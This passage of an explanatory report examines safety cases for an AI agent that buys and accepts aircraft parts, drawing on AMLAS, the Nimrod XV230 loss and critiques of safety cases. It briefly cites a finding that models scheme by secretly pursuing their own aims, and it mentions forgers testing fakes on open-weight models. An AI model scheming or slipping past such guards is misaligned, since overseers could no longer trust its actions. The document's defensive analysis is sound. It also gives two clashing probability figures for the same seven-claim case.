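The company would have to pay for the computers, maintain them and fix security faults itself. It may also have to accept a weaker agent, which would leave more mistakes for the guards and clerks to catch. In the payment tasks described earlier, the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded much less often than GPT-6 Sol.

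Keeping the same model for years also creates a security risk. A forger who learns which open-weight model the company uses can download it and test forgeries on it without raising suspicion until one succeeds. The forger would still not know the company's instructions and guards.

Renting a server for an open-weight model gives less protection against the model being retired. The hosting company DigitalOcean gives 14 days' notice before retiring a model, and Databricks gives three months' notice for some services. The maintenance company could move the same weights to another host, but it would have to repeat its regression tests because the server software could differ.

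For the parts agent, a hosted model with strong guards is probably the better choice at first, because the company can benefit from improvements while it learns what to test. An open-weight model is more attractive for weapons work, where the data must stay in-house and a contract may last for decades.

### Reporting failures

Aviation learns from failures through a reporting system that AI suppliers mostly lack. Under EU law, certain aviation staff who become aware of an occurrence that may pose a significant safety risk must report it within 72 hours. Their employer then has another 72 hours to tell the regulator. The law also protects people who report honest mistakes and supports voluntary reports of lesser problems. Regulators collect the reports in a shared database, so they can spot a recurring fault that looks like a one-off to each company.

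Whether a company must report a failure depends on its effect, not on whether an agent caused it. If the parts agent accepts a forged certificate and a mechanic fits the part, the company will normally have to report it, because using parts of suspect origin is on the list of reportable occurrences. If the agent misreads a digit and a clerk notices while the part is still on the shelf, reporting will usually be voluntary. Mistakes in advertisements or travel bookings fall outside the reporting system.

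The rules do not specifically require companies to report an AI model's name or version. Five companies could therefore report the same misread layout without anyone discovering that they all use the same model. The model's developer may never hear about the problem, since aviation law does not normally treat the developer as a parts supplier. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but a wrong stock entry that a clerk corrects does not count as one.

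The company can improve on this without waiting for new rules by voluntarily reporting near misses, including the model version and type of document, and sending the same details to the supplier. Its procedure should also tell clerks to record a mistake before correcting it in the stock system, because otherwise there may be no evidence of the mistake to report.

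## What would the safety case for one agent contain?

The safety case for the parts agent would argue that one version of the agent, doing a fixed set of tasks with particular checks in place, is at least as safe as the clerks who do the work now. Nobody appears to have published such a case for an agent that buys aircraft parts. But researchers have published reusable outlines of safety arguments, called patterns, and a company could build on three of them.

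### The published patterns

The most detailed pattern covers a single machine-learning component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. At each stage, the developer writes the part of the argument that connects the evidence from that stage to a safety claim.

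The requirements stage is the most useful for the parts agent because it turns a general need into something a tester can measure. In one example, a self-driving car has to identify pedestrians near a crossing, so the box its model draws around each pedestrian may be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that fits the whole person. Similarly, "notice wrong part numbers" could become "flag at least 99% of certificates whose part number differs from the order by one character".

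The maintenance company cannot carry out the data and training stages of AMLAS, because it controls neither the data nor the training of a rented model. Hawkins and colleagues wrote AMLAS mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before they enter service. Habli and colleagues describe a model that recommended drug doses for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It proposed a sudden large change of dose in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. After its developers changed the training objective and the inputs, the model's figure fell to 8%. The maintenance company could not retrain its model in this way, so if the parts agent accepted certificates too readily, the company could only rewrite the agent's instructions, add a guard or switch to another model.

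AMLAS also takes the safety requirements of the wider system as given. Habli and colleagues place AMLAS inside a larger case, the BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded"). The top level is an ethical argument about who benefits and who bears the risk. The next level is an argument about the whole system, covering each hazard within and outside the intended conditions. The bottom level contains arguments about the models, with AMLAS for models trained for one purpose and a separate argument for general-purpose models.

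The ethical argument matters even for office work, because the company gets the savings from the parts agent while passengers and mechanics bear most of the risk. The company should at least show that the agent does not increase that risk. The system argument would cover cases such as a certificate in Turkish, which the agent should pass to a clerk if the company has tested it only in English.

The argument for general-purpose models is the least developed part. Habli and colleagues say that research on it is at an early stage and has not had independent scrutiny. Evidence that a model cannot help build a weapon does not show that it can read a serial number. The company could fill this gap by treating the whole agent, including its instructions and tools, as a component with one purpose, and testing it against requirements like those in AMLAS. The BIG argument allows the company to link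 such a component to the developer's evidence about the underlying model.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) contains the newest of the three patterns. Lee, Zhu and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and wrote templates for four situations: testing keeps revealing new hazards, nobody knows the right answer, the system keeps changing, or the case depends on numerical limits. They found that researchers often claim a system is no worse than an existing one without saying how safe the existing one is. At most 10% of the studies linked their claims to monitoring in service.

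Their case study resembles the parts agent's work. A government pilot replaced one of the two people who score each tender with GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. No tender has a definitively correct score, so Lee and colleagues measured how consistent the two reviewers were with each other. On 200 synthetic tenders, inconsistency was 2.8% between a person and the AI, and 3.0% between two people. Both were below a 5% limit, and Lee and colleagues conclude that the AI reviewer can be safely adopted.

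The difference of 0.2 percentage points is less than half a tender, so the result shows at most that the two arrangements are similar. Agreement also does not show that a decision is correct. If an agent and a clerk both accept a forged certificate, they agree, so the AOG forgeries would have counted as successes by this measure. Unlike a tender score, a certificate has a right answer, because the issuer either issued it or did not. The company should therefore measure agreement only for matters of judgement, such as which of two approved suppliers is better.

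The outline below is an illustration for an invented company. It takes its structure from the BIG argument, its approach to requirements from AMLAS and its claim about model changes from Lee and colleagues. Feakins and colleagues object to a proposal to turn safety-case arguments into fixed standards, because each case has to suit its own setting. A real company would need to identify its own hazards, set its own limits and gather its own evidence.

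### The top claim

- Claim: the parts agent, together with its guards and the staff around it, is acceptably safe for buying and accepting parts for civil airliners at one maintenance base.
- Meaning of "acceptably safe": no more unfit parts reach a mechanic than when clerks do the work without the agent, and the company has taken every further precaution whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the benefit.
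- Scope: certificates in English from 40 listed issuers, and at most 300 acceptances a day. The agent does not choose alternative part numbers, send controlled drawings or calculate how many flights a part has left.
- Conditions: the model version, instructions and tools are the ones the company tested, the guard is running, and a trained clerk is on duty.
- Outside these conditions: a conventional program withdraws the agent's permission to accept parts, and clerks take over.

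Comparing the agent with clerks is simple when someone has already counted the clerks' mistakes. In another example from Habli and colleagues, a satellite system for detecting wildfires must raise no more false alarms than the existing service, which averages 52 a month. The maintenance company probably has no equivalent figure for its clerks. The UK CAA published *Part 145 Guidance for developing a receiving & inspection system* (2024) in response to concern that unairworthy parts are ending up on aircraft, so current performance is not perfect, but the guidance gives no error rate.

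The company could measure the rate by putting the same 300 altered certificates through both processes, clerks alone and the agent with its clerk. It has to compare complete processes because a clerk who knows that the agent has already read a certificate may check it less carefully. Hawkins and colleagues advise developers to allow for this effect, called automation bias, when deciding how reliable the machine has to be.

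Suppose the clerks alone accept nine of the altered certificates, the agent with its clerk accepts three, and no certificate is accepted by both. This threefold difference could be due to chance. If the two processes were equally good, the agent with its clerk would still make three or fewer of the 12 mistakes about 7% of the time. If 600 certificates gave the same proportions (18 mistakes and six), the equivalent probability would be about 1%.

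Both processes should also have the same tools. If the company introduces the agent together with a service that confirms certificates with their issuers, the service may account for most of the improvement, and clerks could use it without an agent. The company should also compare results for each type of part and certificate layout, not only the totals.

A test with altered certificates misses some of what clerks contribute. Habli and colleagues describe a study of intensive care in which the written procedure required a prescription before a nurse gave a drug, but nurses sometimes had to start without one in emergencies. Stores clerks probably also do useful things that are not in the manual, such as phoning a friend at the manufacturer when a box looks wrong. Someone should watch the clerks at work before the company decides what the agent is replacing.

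Under the British "as low as reasonably practicable" rule, it would not be enough for the agent to make clearly fewer mistakes than the clerks. If confirming certificates with issuers is cheap and catches forgeries, the company should do that too.

### Seven supporting claims

The table breaks the top claim into seven subclaims. A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. The company must either answer each defeater or record it as a remaining doubt.

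| Claim | Argument | Evidence needed | Available today? | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards: the company knows how the agent could contribute to harm | Clerks, mechanics and engineers have analysed the whole process, and every hazard has a control | The hazard analysis, an outside review and near-miss reports | Yes | There is a hazard that nobody thought of |
| Authority: the agent cannot act outside its permitted tasks, and a clerk can stop it | The agent's login and the guard block everything else, whatever the model writes | A proof or thorough test of the guard, and failed attempts to get past it | Yes | Another route into the stock system, such as a spreadsheet upload, avoids the guard |
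| Error rate: the agent rarely makes an unsafe mistake | The agent has passed tests that resemble its real work, with a separate limit for each type of part | 3,000 lines without an unsafe mistake for a limit of one in 1,000, or 300,000 for one in 100,000 | For cabin fittings, yes; for engine parts, no | Suppliers or forgers send something unlike the tests |
| Checks: people and programs catch most of the remaining mistakes | Each check uses information that did not come from the agent | Results on planted errors, including errors that the agent missed | Partly: 300 planted errors take about seven months | A forgery deceives both the agent and the clerk |
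| Records: the company can reconstruct any acceptance | Software outside the agent stores what the agent read and did, and who approved it | Monthly audits of randomly chosen purchases | Mostly: the model's supplier holds some of the records | The record is complete, but a document in it is false |
| Changes: no untested version accepts parts | The company fixes every version it controls and repeats its tests after each change | Version records and test results | Partly: the company cannot see the supplier's servers | The supplier changes something without notice |
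| People: staff have the skill and time to do their part | Training covers the agent's typical mistakes, and the workload leaves time for checking | Training records, time spent per line, and practice in stopping the agent | Yes | When repairs run late, clerks approve parts without looking |

The safety case should link its claims about hazards to its claims about authority. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* proposes turning hazards into exact rules about where data may go and in what order an agent may use its tools, which a guard can then enforce. If no exact rule can describe a hazard, such as a convincing forgery, the claim about checks needs to cover it. The case is incomplete if any hazard has neither a rule nor a check.

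The usual training is not enough to support the claim about people. The UK CAA's guidance gives a minimum syllabus for staff who receive parts, including how to identify components, determine their status and keep records. It also says that stores staff may ask specialists for help with complex items such as engines. The company would have to add the agent's typical mistakes to the syllabus. It should also keep the specialists available, because a clerk who is unsure about an engine part may otherwise defer to the agent.

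Comparing the table with another list is a quick way to look for gaps. A companion to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) sets out ten principles for managing the risks of agents, including least privilege, interruptibility and human oversight. One of them, adversarial resilience, has no row of its own because forgeries and hidden instructions affect the claims about error rate, checks and authority. A company that expects many attacks might add a row for it.

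Small doubts about each claim can add up to a large doubt about the whole case. If an assessor is 95% sure of each of the seven claims, and the doubts do not overlap, the chance that all seven are true is only 65%:

1 − 7 × 0.05 = 0.65

If an assessor were 95% sure of each of the seven claims, and the claims were independent, the chance that all seven are true would be about 70% (0.95^7). To be 95% sure of all seven without assuming anything about how the doubts overlap, the assessor would have to be about 99.3% sure of each. That figure seems hard to justify for the claims about error rate or people. Listing specific doubts is therefore more honest than giving one percentage for the whole case.

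### One claim followed to the bottom

The company needs to show that it does not accept parts with invalid certificates. The argument for an engine part might run:

- The guard keeps every part in quarantine until the issuer has confirmed its certificate. Evidence: a proof of the guard, and failed attempts to get past it.
- The confirmation comes from the real issuer. Evidence: the contact details come from the company's own verified list, never from the certificate or the seller.
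- The confirmation is correct. Assumption: the issuer's records are accurate.
- The part in the box is the one on the certificate. Evidence: the stores worker reads the serial number from the part. If it has no serial number, this is an assumption.
- Nothing has made the part unfit since the issuer signed the certificate. Evidence: a damage check, and a search of regulators' warnings. Assumption: anyone who knows of hidden damage, or of a theft, has reported it.

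The agent's opinion of the certificate does not appear in this argument. A result that Huang proves explains why it could not carry the claim. Let q(x) be everything a checker can see of case x, and let f(x) be the right answer. A checker can be right about every case only if cases that look the same have the same answer:

if q(x) = q(y), then f(x) = f(y)

A genuine certificate and a perfect forgery produce the same scan, but the checker should accept the first and reject the second. No checker given only the scan can be right about both, however capable the model is and however long the company tests it. The company needs more information, and the issuer is the best source.

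The guard also needs the issuer's reply in a form it can read. If the issuer answers "we have no record of this certificate, but the format looks like ours", a language model could misread this as a confirmation. The issuer could instead reply through a web service that returns only "confirmed" or "not confirmed". If an issuer replies by email, a clerk should read the reply.

Confirmation is becoming easier. An industry coalition formed after the AOG fraud surveyed its members and other companies. GE Aerospace reports that 70% of respondents had taken action towards digital release certificates and similar tools, and the other 30% intended to in the coming years. "Taken action" could mean anything from a plan to a working system, so the figure does not show how many certificates a buyer can check today. An earlier GE Aerospace report on the coalition's work mentions a Boeing trial of a digitally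 signed American release certificate with one large airline customer. Aviation Business Journal's *Aviation Supply Chain Group Report Shows Progress* describes a tool that verifies who signed a certificate, whether they work for the issuer and whether they had the authority to sign. Such a tool might have exposed the quality managers that Zamora invented.

If issuers confirmed 70% of the parts agent's certificates promptly, 60 of its 200 daily lines would still have to wait in quarantine or go through another check. Buying from accredited suppliers would reduce the risk for those lines, but the UK CAA says that a supplier's accreditation does not release a maintenance company from its own duty to check parts.

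A confirmed certificate may also belong to an unfit part. AviationPros reports that in January 2026 the European regulator warned that someone had stolen 12 containers of engine parts on their way to disposal. The parts included 625 with serial numbers, some of them critical to an engine. If a thief sold one with its old certificate, the issuer could truthfully confirm that the certificate was genuine. A guard can compare serial numbers with the regulator's list, but only after the theft has been discovered.

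Parts without serial numbers are even harder to verify. According to GE Aerospace, most of the parts in the AOG case were items like bolts, washers and bushings. A dishonest seller could obtain one genuine certificate for 200 washers, copy it, and send a copy with each of several bags of cheap washers. The issuer would confirm the certificate each time. The argument for a bag of washers therefore depends on the assumption that the seller is honest.

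The company can make this assumption safer by buying such parts only from the manufacturer or a distributor the manufacturer names, or by sending samples to a laboratory. Issuers could help by recording each request, since three buyers asking about the same 200 washers would be a warning sign.

Clerks also rely on the seller's honesty, so the assumption alone does not make the agent worse than the present process. But an agent can write to 40 sellers as easily as to four, and the cheapest quote may come from a seller that nobody at the company knows. This is another reason to keep the agent from editing the approved list. A person should judge how a supplier identifies the source of its parts, which UK CAA's *GM3 145.A.42(b)(i) Components* includes among the points to consider in first and later evaluations of a supplier.

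### What the company could approve now

The case could support three versions of the agent for different parts of the work. A drafting agent fills in the forms, and a clerk makes the decision from the original documents. An agent acting under approval prepares the acceptance, which takes effect when a clerk approves it. An agent acting alone accepts the part without a clerk's approval.

| Type of part | Version the case supports now | Reason |
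|---|---|---|
| Parts with a serial number and a certificate that the issuer has confirmed | Acting under approval | The confirmation and the serial number do not depend on the agent |
| Cabin fittings from known issuers | Acting under approval | Mistakes do little harm, and the company can soon collect enough evidence for the agent to act alone |
| Engine bolts, washers and similar parts without serial numbers | Drafting | The choice of seller is the main protection, so a person should make it |
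| Parts that must come out after a set number of flights | Drafting, and only to find the records | A conventional program does the subtraction, and a clerk checks both figures |
| Any other part whose issuer has not replied | Drafting | The company has no independent evidence that the certificate is genuine |

If a part fits more than one row, the stricter version applies. The agent could already place orders alone, as long as the guard limits it to approved suppliers and the part number the mechanic requested. A wrong order would mostly cause delay, because the part would still have to pass the acceptance checks.

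No type of part yet qualifies for the agent to accept alone. Cabin fittings would probably be the first. If they make up 40 of the 200 daily lines, the company would have 3,000 results for them in about 15 weeks, and could let the agent accept cabin fittings alone if none of those results was unsafe. For engine parts, neither the evidence on error rates nor the evidence on checks is good enough.

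In the approval version, the clerk's main job is the blind check of the part number on the label. This version should not depend on clerks spotting forgeries, because the company does not yet know how many they miss.

The claim about people also limits how much the company can save. Suppose 140 lines a day take two minutes each to approve, and the 60 drafted lines take five minutes each. The total is nine hours and 40 minutes, too much for one clerk on an eight-hour shift. If the company budgets for only one clerk, the claim that staff have enough time is false.

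### Remaining doubt and the signature

Dykstra recommends that the argument for an agent keep track of delegated authority, evidence that AI helped to produce, changes in assumptions, remaining unknowns and events that would make the argument invalid. For the parts agent, the main entries might be:

| Remaining doubt | Event that reopens the case |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows how often the agent or the clerks would accept a skilled forgery | An issuer or regulator reports a forgery in the company's stock |
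| Parts without serial numbers may not be the ones on the certificate | A sample fails a laboratory test |
| Planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones | A mechanic finds a kind of mistake that the tests left out |
| The model's supplier may change its servers without notice | The agent fails a test that it used to pass |
| A language model helped to write the hazard analysis, and reviewers may have missed its mistakes | A near miss reveals a hazard that is not in the analysis |

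Each entry needs a named person who watches for the event and can suspend the agent. Otherwise a laboratory could report a failed sample to the purchasing office while the agent kept accepting washers from the same seller.

A manager with day-to-day responsibility for receiving parts should own the case and keep it up to date. The UK CAA's guidance already expects a company to name the people responsible for this work in its manual. Under the wording of a recent CAA consultation, the company must also make clear who deputises during a long absence. The case should likewise name who is responsible for the agent and who deputises for them during a long absence.

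Someone who did not build or buy the agent should then try to find faults in the case. Internal auditors are the natural choice because they already check how the company receives parts, but they may need outside help with the tests of the language model. The reviewer should record objections in the case even if the owner disagrees.

The accountable manager should sign. This person must ensure that the company has the resources to do its maintenance properly, and can therefore pay for a second clerk or refuse to use the agent without one. But the consultation text requires the accountable manager to have only a basic understanding of the regulation, which is not enough to judge a proof of the guard or a test of 3,000 lines. The owner should therefore explain the decision and the remaining doubts on one page in plain words, and attach the reviewer's objections.

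The model's developer and the firm that built the agent can vouch only for what they control, such as which model version was running on a given day. They can't accept the remaining risk on the maintenance company's behalf. The regulator would not normally sign the case either, but the company should send it a copy before the agent starts work. The UK CAA's guidance says companies must notify the regulator of proposed changes to the organisation, and a new way of accepting parts is likely to require a change to the manual.

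The accountable manager's signature should cover one version of the agent, a list of permitted tasks and a fixed period, such as six months. If the company wants the agent to accept cabin fittings on its own after 15 weeks, the manager has to sign again, with the 3,000 results attached.

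## Do safety cases make systems safer?

Nobody has shown that safety cases make systems safer. Many engineers who write them find them useful, but researchers have not measured whether they reduce accidents. A poor safety case can do harm by persuading people that a dangerous system is safe, as happened with the Nimrod, a British military patrol aircraft.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, the Royal Air Force's Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, then exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent review, published in October 2009. The review's summary, *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and caught fire on a hot-air duct. The design faults arose when the manufacturers fitted the duct in about 1969, added more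 hot-air equipment in about 1979 and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

The Nimrod aircraft's safety case should have exposed the danger. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two parts, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod team wrote the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage from the review quoted in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books.

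BAE listed the hazard that destroyed XV230 as H73. But it left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and H73 was in both groups. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that the work was complete and deliberately did not disclose how much was unfinished. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The ministry's team did not read them carefully, and later rated H73 "tolerable".

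Haddon-Cave blames a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. That record was weak evidence, because the aircraft had carried permanent refuelling equipment for only about half that time and had flown much more intensively since the late 1990s.

In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave adds that nobody at the Nimrod's base had helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. The sign-off took place during a slide presentation. He found similar faults in other military safety cases, and calls the result "paper safety". Outside consultants wrote long, obscure documents that gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, and auditors checked the process but not the content.

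BAE responded that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. Most of the wreckage disappeared, so the source of the fuel can only be judged on probability. But the criticism of the safety case doesn't depend on where the fuel came from, because BAE left hazard H73 unassessed.

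Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident, and he still calls the method invaluable. He recommended that safety cases be short, written in-house with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renamed "risk cases". According to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009), the ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, but Feakins and colleagues say that the ministry considered and rejected risk cases.

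The parts agent could easily get a safety case like the Nimrod's. The vendor would write it, a consultant would approve it from the slides, and the accountable manager would sign without knowing which hazards nobody had assessed. The page the manager signs should therefore give the number of open hazards and describe the worst ones. The clerks should also help write the case, since they know which checks people skip when a repair is late.

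### The objection to arguing for safety

Nancy Leveson, the MIT engineer who developed the hazard analysis method STPA, thinks safety cases have a problem more basic than careless work. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe, and objects that people making such an argument tend to notice the evidence that supports it and overlook the rest, which is known as confirmation bias. Hobbs goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (2015), writing that researchers have shown it to be extremely difficult, or even impossible, to keep this bias out of a safety case.

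Leveson also wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that Leveson gives no source for this and that North Sea data do not support it. Wilkinson helped to develop the British offshore safety case regime, so he has a stake in the answer. The data he cites start several years after the regime began, so they can't show whether accidents became rarer when it was introduced.

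Wilkinson largely agrees with Leveson about confirmation bias. He says this bias is why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much weight on challenge by the regulator. But in *NYTimes* (2014), an exchange on an engineers' mailing list, the engineer Andrew Rae attributes to Leveson the concern that a regulator who reads a well-organised argument for safety may start to think like its author. Peter Ladkin, a professor at the University of Bielefeld, asks in reply why the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias.

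Ladkin's question is fair, but the Nimrod had an independent adviser, which did not help because the adviser did not read the reports. An inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash heard a similar complaint, that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what was happening in practice. A reviewer of the parts agent's safety case should therefore spend a day in the stores department and try to get an unfit part past the checks.

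Another reply is eliminative argumentation, which makes the search for defeaters part of the method. The people writing the safety case become more confident in a claim only as they answer the defeaters they have listed. This gives them a reason to look for defeaters, although they still choose which ones to list and decide when they have answered one. The method may also be no substitute for hazard analysis. Mallory Graydon, a NASA researcher, points out that many so-called defeaters are hazards or failure conditions, not flaws in the reasoning.

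The people writing a safety case can also change its main claim. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, advised Haddon-Cave's review that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where more work is needed. For the parts agent, the main claim could be that the company has controlled each known way the agent could put an unfit part on an aircraft, apart from those on an attached list. A hazard that is still open then counts against the claim. People could approve the Nimrod safety case while H73 was still open, so the company also needs a rule that the agent can't start work until someone has assessed every serious hazard.

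### What studies have found

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Holloway and Knight examined three safety cases from industry and found a significant number of logical fallacies, which followed common themes. A typical fallacy is to treat a lack of evidence for a problem as evidence that there is no problem. The parts agent's safety case would contain this fallacy if the company argued that the agent was safe because no mechanic had ever reported a forged certificate, when mechanics have no way to recognise a good forgery.

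Three safety cases are too few to show how common fallacies are in general. A bad argument also doesn't prove that the system is dangerous. In *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias* (2014), another message to the mailing list, Ladkin notes that some systems are acceptably safe even though the argument for them has many flaws. To find out whether safety cases prevent harm, researchers have to look at what happens to the systems.

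Few have tried to measure whether safety cases make systems safer. In 2003 the consultancy Vectra reviewed the literature on the perceived benefits and drawbacks of the British safety case regime. Wilkinson reports that Vectra found good support for the view that safety cases improve how companies identify and control hazards. Some companies had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before. Vectra found mixed views on safety culture, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost. The review is useful evidence of what people in the industry believed, but it didn't measure accidents.

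A 2017 study for NASA, led by Rinehart, used interviews and published work to assess how effective assurance cases are. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins point out in *Safety Cases* that the interviewees were reporting on themselves and that the published work included very little systematic research. They consider reports of large projects that succeeded with safety cases to be little more than detailed anecdotes, and conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is "poor". Their conclusion carries extra weight because all three work at York, where much of the modern method comes from.

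Accident statistics are unlikely to show whether safety cases make systems safer, because major accidents are rare. Suppose an industry has one every five years on average, and then a regulator introduces safety cases. The industry would need 15 years without a major accident before anyone could be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. Even if safety cases halved the rate, the chance of going 15 years without one would be only 22%. Minor injuries don't help much either, since Wilkinson notes that they do not correlate with the risk of a disaster.

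Habli and colleagues say that most other safety activities lack this kind of evidence too. They suggest asking whether safety cases work better than the alternatives, because a company that pays for a safety case has less money for other precautions. The main alternative is a detailed standard written for one industry. Nobody has written one for agents that buy aircraft parts, so for now the maintenance company has to work out its own argument, whether or not safety cases are the better method in general. But if it can afford only one, it should buy a service that confirms certificates with their issuers rather than another 50 pages of argument.

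### The dispute over advanced AI models

AI developers took up safety cases partly because nuclear power, aviation and other dangerous industries use them. Feakins and colleagues, also at York, argue that this reason holds only if developers adopt those industries' methods as well as the name. They think published safety cases for advanced models leave out much of what matters.

Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is that much of this work focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release, when a safety case should cover the model's whole life. They also object to a proposal for a separate safety case for the first stage of training, because it splits up decisions that affect each other.

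Feakins and colleagues also find the choice of hazards too narrow. An influential framework by Clymer and colleagues focuses on catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model with the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches that level. An airliner crash caused by a counterfeit engine part would probably not count as a catastrophe under this definition.

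Feakins and colleagues propose starting with a list of hazards and recording what the developer does about each one at every stage. One of their examples is a model that could help someone to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon:

- The training data contain relevant information, and the developer can't remove all of it because there is too much data.
- The developer uses human feedback to train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but this works imperfectly.
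- The developer therefore adds "deliberative alignment", which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers.
- A named person decides whether to accept the risk that remains, including side effects such as a model that flatters its users because of the human feedback.

To show the effect of a single step, they cite OpenAI and Apollo Research, which reported that deliberative alignment cut scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) from over 10% to under 1%. The example shows how to organise such evidence, but not how much remaining risk is acceptable.

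The passages that Feakins and colleagues quote from the AI researchers' own papers show that some of the criticised omissions are deliberate limits or unfinished work, not misunderstandings. Clymer and colleagues chose to focus on release decisions, and say that their framework "could also be adapted to decisions about whether to continue AI training". Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is "still little clarity" about what a safety case for an advanced model would look like. Hilton and colleagues list the choice of notation and top claim among the open problems.

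Concentrating on the finished model is also practical, because nobody knows which training choices reliably make a language model safe, whereas engineers know which design choices make an engine safe. Developers therefore tend to argue that a model is unable to cause a certain harm, or that safeguards would stop any attempt. They can test both claims without understanding how training produced the model's behaviour.

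Other AI researchers also have doubts. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, observe that the top claim is often a yes-or-no statement, for example that releasing a system poses no unacceptable risk, although the evidence usually leaves some uncertainty. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people think and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. This is close to Leveson's objection. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

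The York critique is persuasive about what developers leave out, but less so about how much safer their models would be if they included it, because that depends on how well the traditional methods work. Habli co-wrote both this critique and the earlier paper that described the evidence for those methods as poor.

### When AI writes the safety case

A company with an AI agent may well want AI to write the agent's safety case. The engineering company AtkinsRéalis already uses agents on defence safety cases, to search design documents and operating procedures for evidence that supports each safety claim. Robert Smithies of AtkinsRéalis told Powell, in an interview for BCS, the British professional body for computing, that the system does not write content or make decisions. When it finds no evidence, it reports the gap. Engineers say it saves them about 20% of their time.

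That modest use of AI still carries some risk. The team also tested how well the AI could grade the strength of the arguments, and a busy engineer might accept those grades without checking them. The team checked the system against completed safety cases, so a system that reproduced the mistakes in an old case could score well. And an agent that looks only for supporting evidence automates the habit that Leveson warns about. The company could also ask the agent for documents that contradict each claim. For the Nimrod, such a search might have found records of the hot-air duct that burst on another aircraft in November 2004, four months before the safety case was finished.

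The FAA's AI roadmap mentions generating certification documents automatically. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), a report by two NASA researchers, quotes the roadmap and examines whether such ideas have a scientific basis. It concludes that "much remains to be demonstrated" before language models are fit to write or assess assurance arguments (quoted in Pascal, an online newsletter). Models have improved greatly since then, but that alone does not show they are fit for this work.

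Bloomfield (2025), in *People struggle to produce good assurance cases*, asks whether people write good safety cases in spite of the struggle or because of it. Habli and colleagues also raise the possibility that safety cases work by making engineers understand their system better. If so, a company that gets its safety case from a model in ten minutes would miss most of the benefit, even if the document were perfect. Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry's Nimrod team had "outsourced its thinking", and a company can do that even more easily with a model than with a consultant.

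Experiments suggest that AI can produce the parts of a safety case more easily than it can connect them. *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (Ikhwantri and Marijan, 2026) compared cases written by GPT-4o with seven written by people. The AI's cases had counterparts for 99% of the human authors' claims, pieces of evidence and other elements in one group, and 75% in the other. But the links between these elements matched the human ones poorly, scoring 0.18 and 0.50 out of 1.

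The 99% and 75% figures are probably too high. The published formula pairs elements without requiring any minimum similarity, and the average similarity of the texts was only 0.04 to 0.10. However, two good engineers might link the same claims differently, so a low link score doesn't prove the AI's argument was wrong. GPT-4o is also an old model, and current ones would probably do better.

A safety case can be well organised and cite many sources but still be unsound. In *An Agentic RAG and Evaluation Framework for Assurance Case Generation* (2026), Ikhwantri, Lasa Ojanguren and colleagues had an agent write 70 short cybersecurity cases for a wildfire-monitoring product. Of the 356 pieces of evidence in them, 307 (86%) referred to a source in the company's documents. The researchers say this figure measures traceability, not whether the evidence is correct. In a safety case for the parts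 agent, for example, an AI might write that the guard blocks every unconfirmed part and cite a real test report. If the report covers last year's version of the guard, it doesn't support that claim about the current version.

AI can also look for weaknesses in a safety case, but people may not agree on which of its objections are good. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) examines 171 AI-written objections, called defeaters, to two safety cases, one for a car's cruise control and one for a particle accelerator. Two experts scored how well each defeater stated the flaw, where it was and why it mattered. Their agreement ranged from −0.02 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When they scored the explanations of why a flaw mattered in the cruise control case, they gave the same score to 42 of 75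 defeaters, about as many as expected by chance.

Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the scoring, and it agreed with the individual experts more consistently than they agreed with each other. Because the program learned from the defeaters on which the two experts had agreed, it can apply their shared standard more evenly, but its scores aren't evidence that the standard is right.

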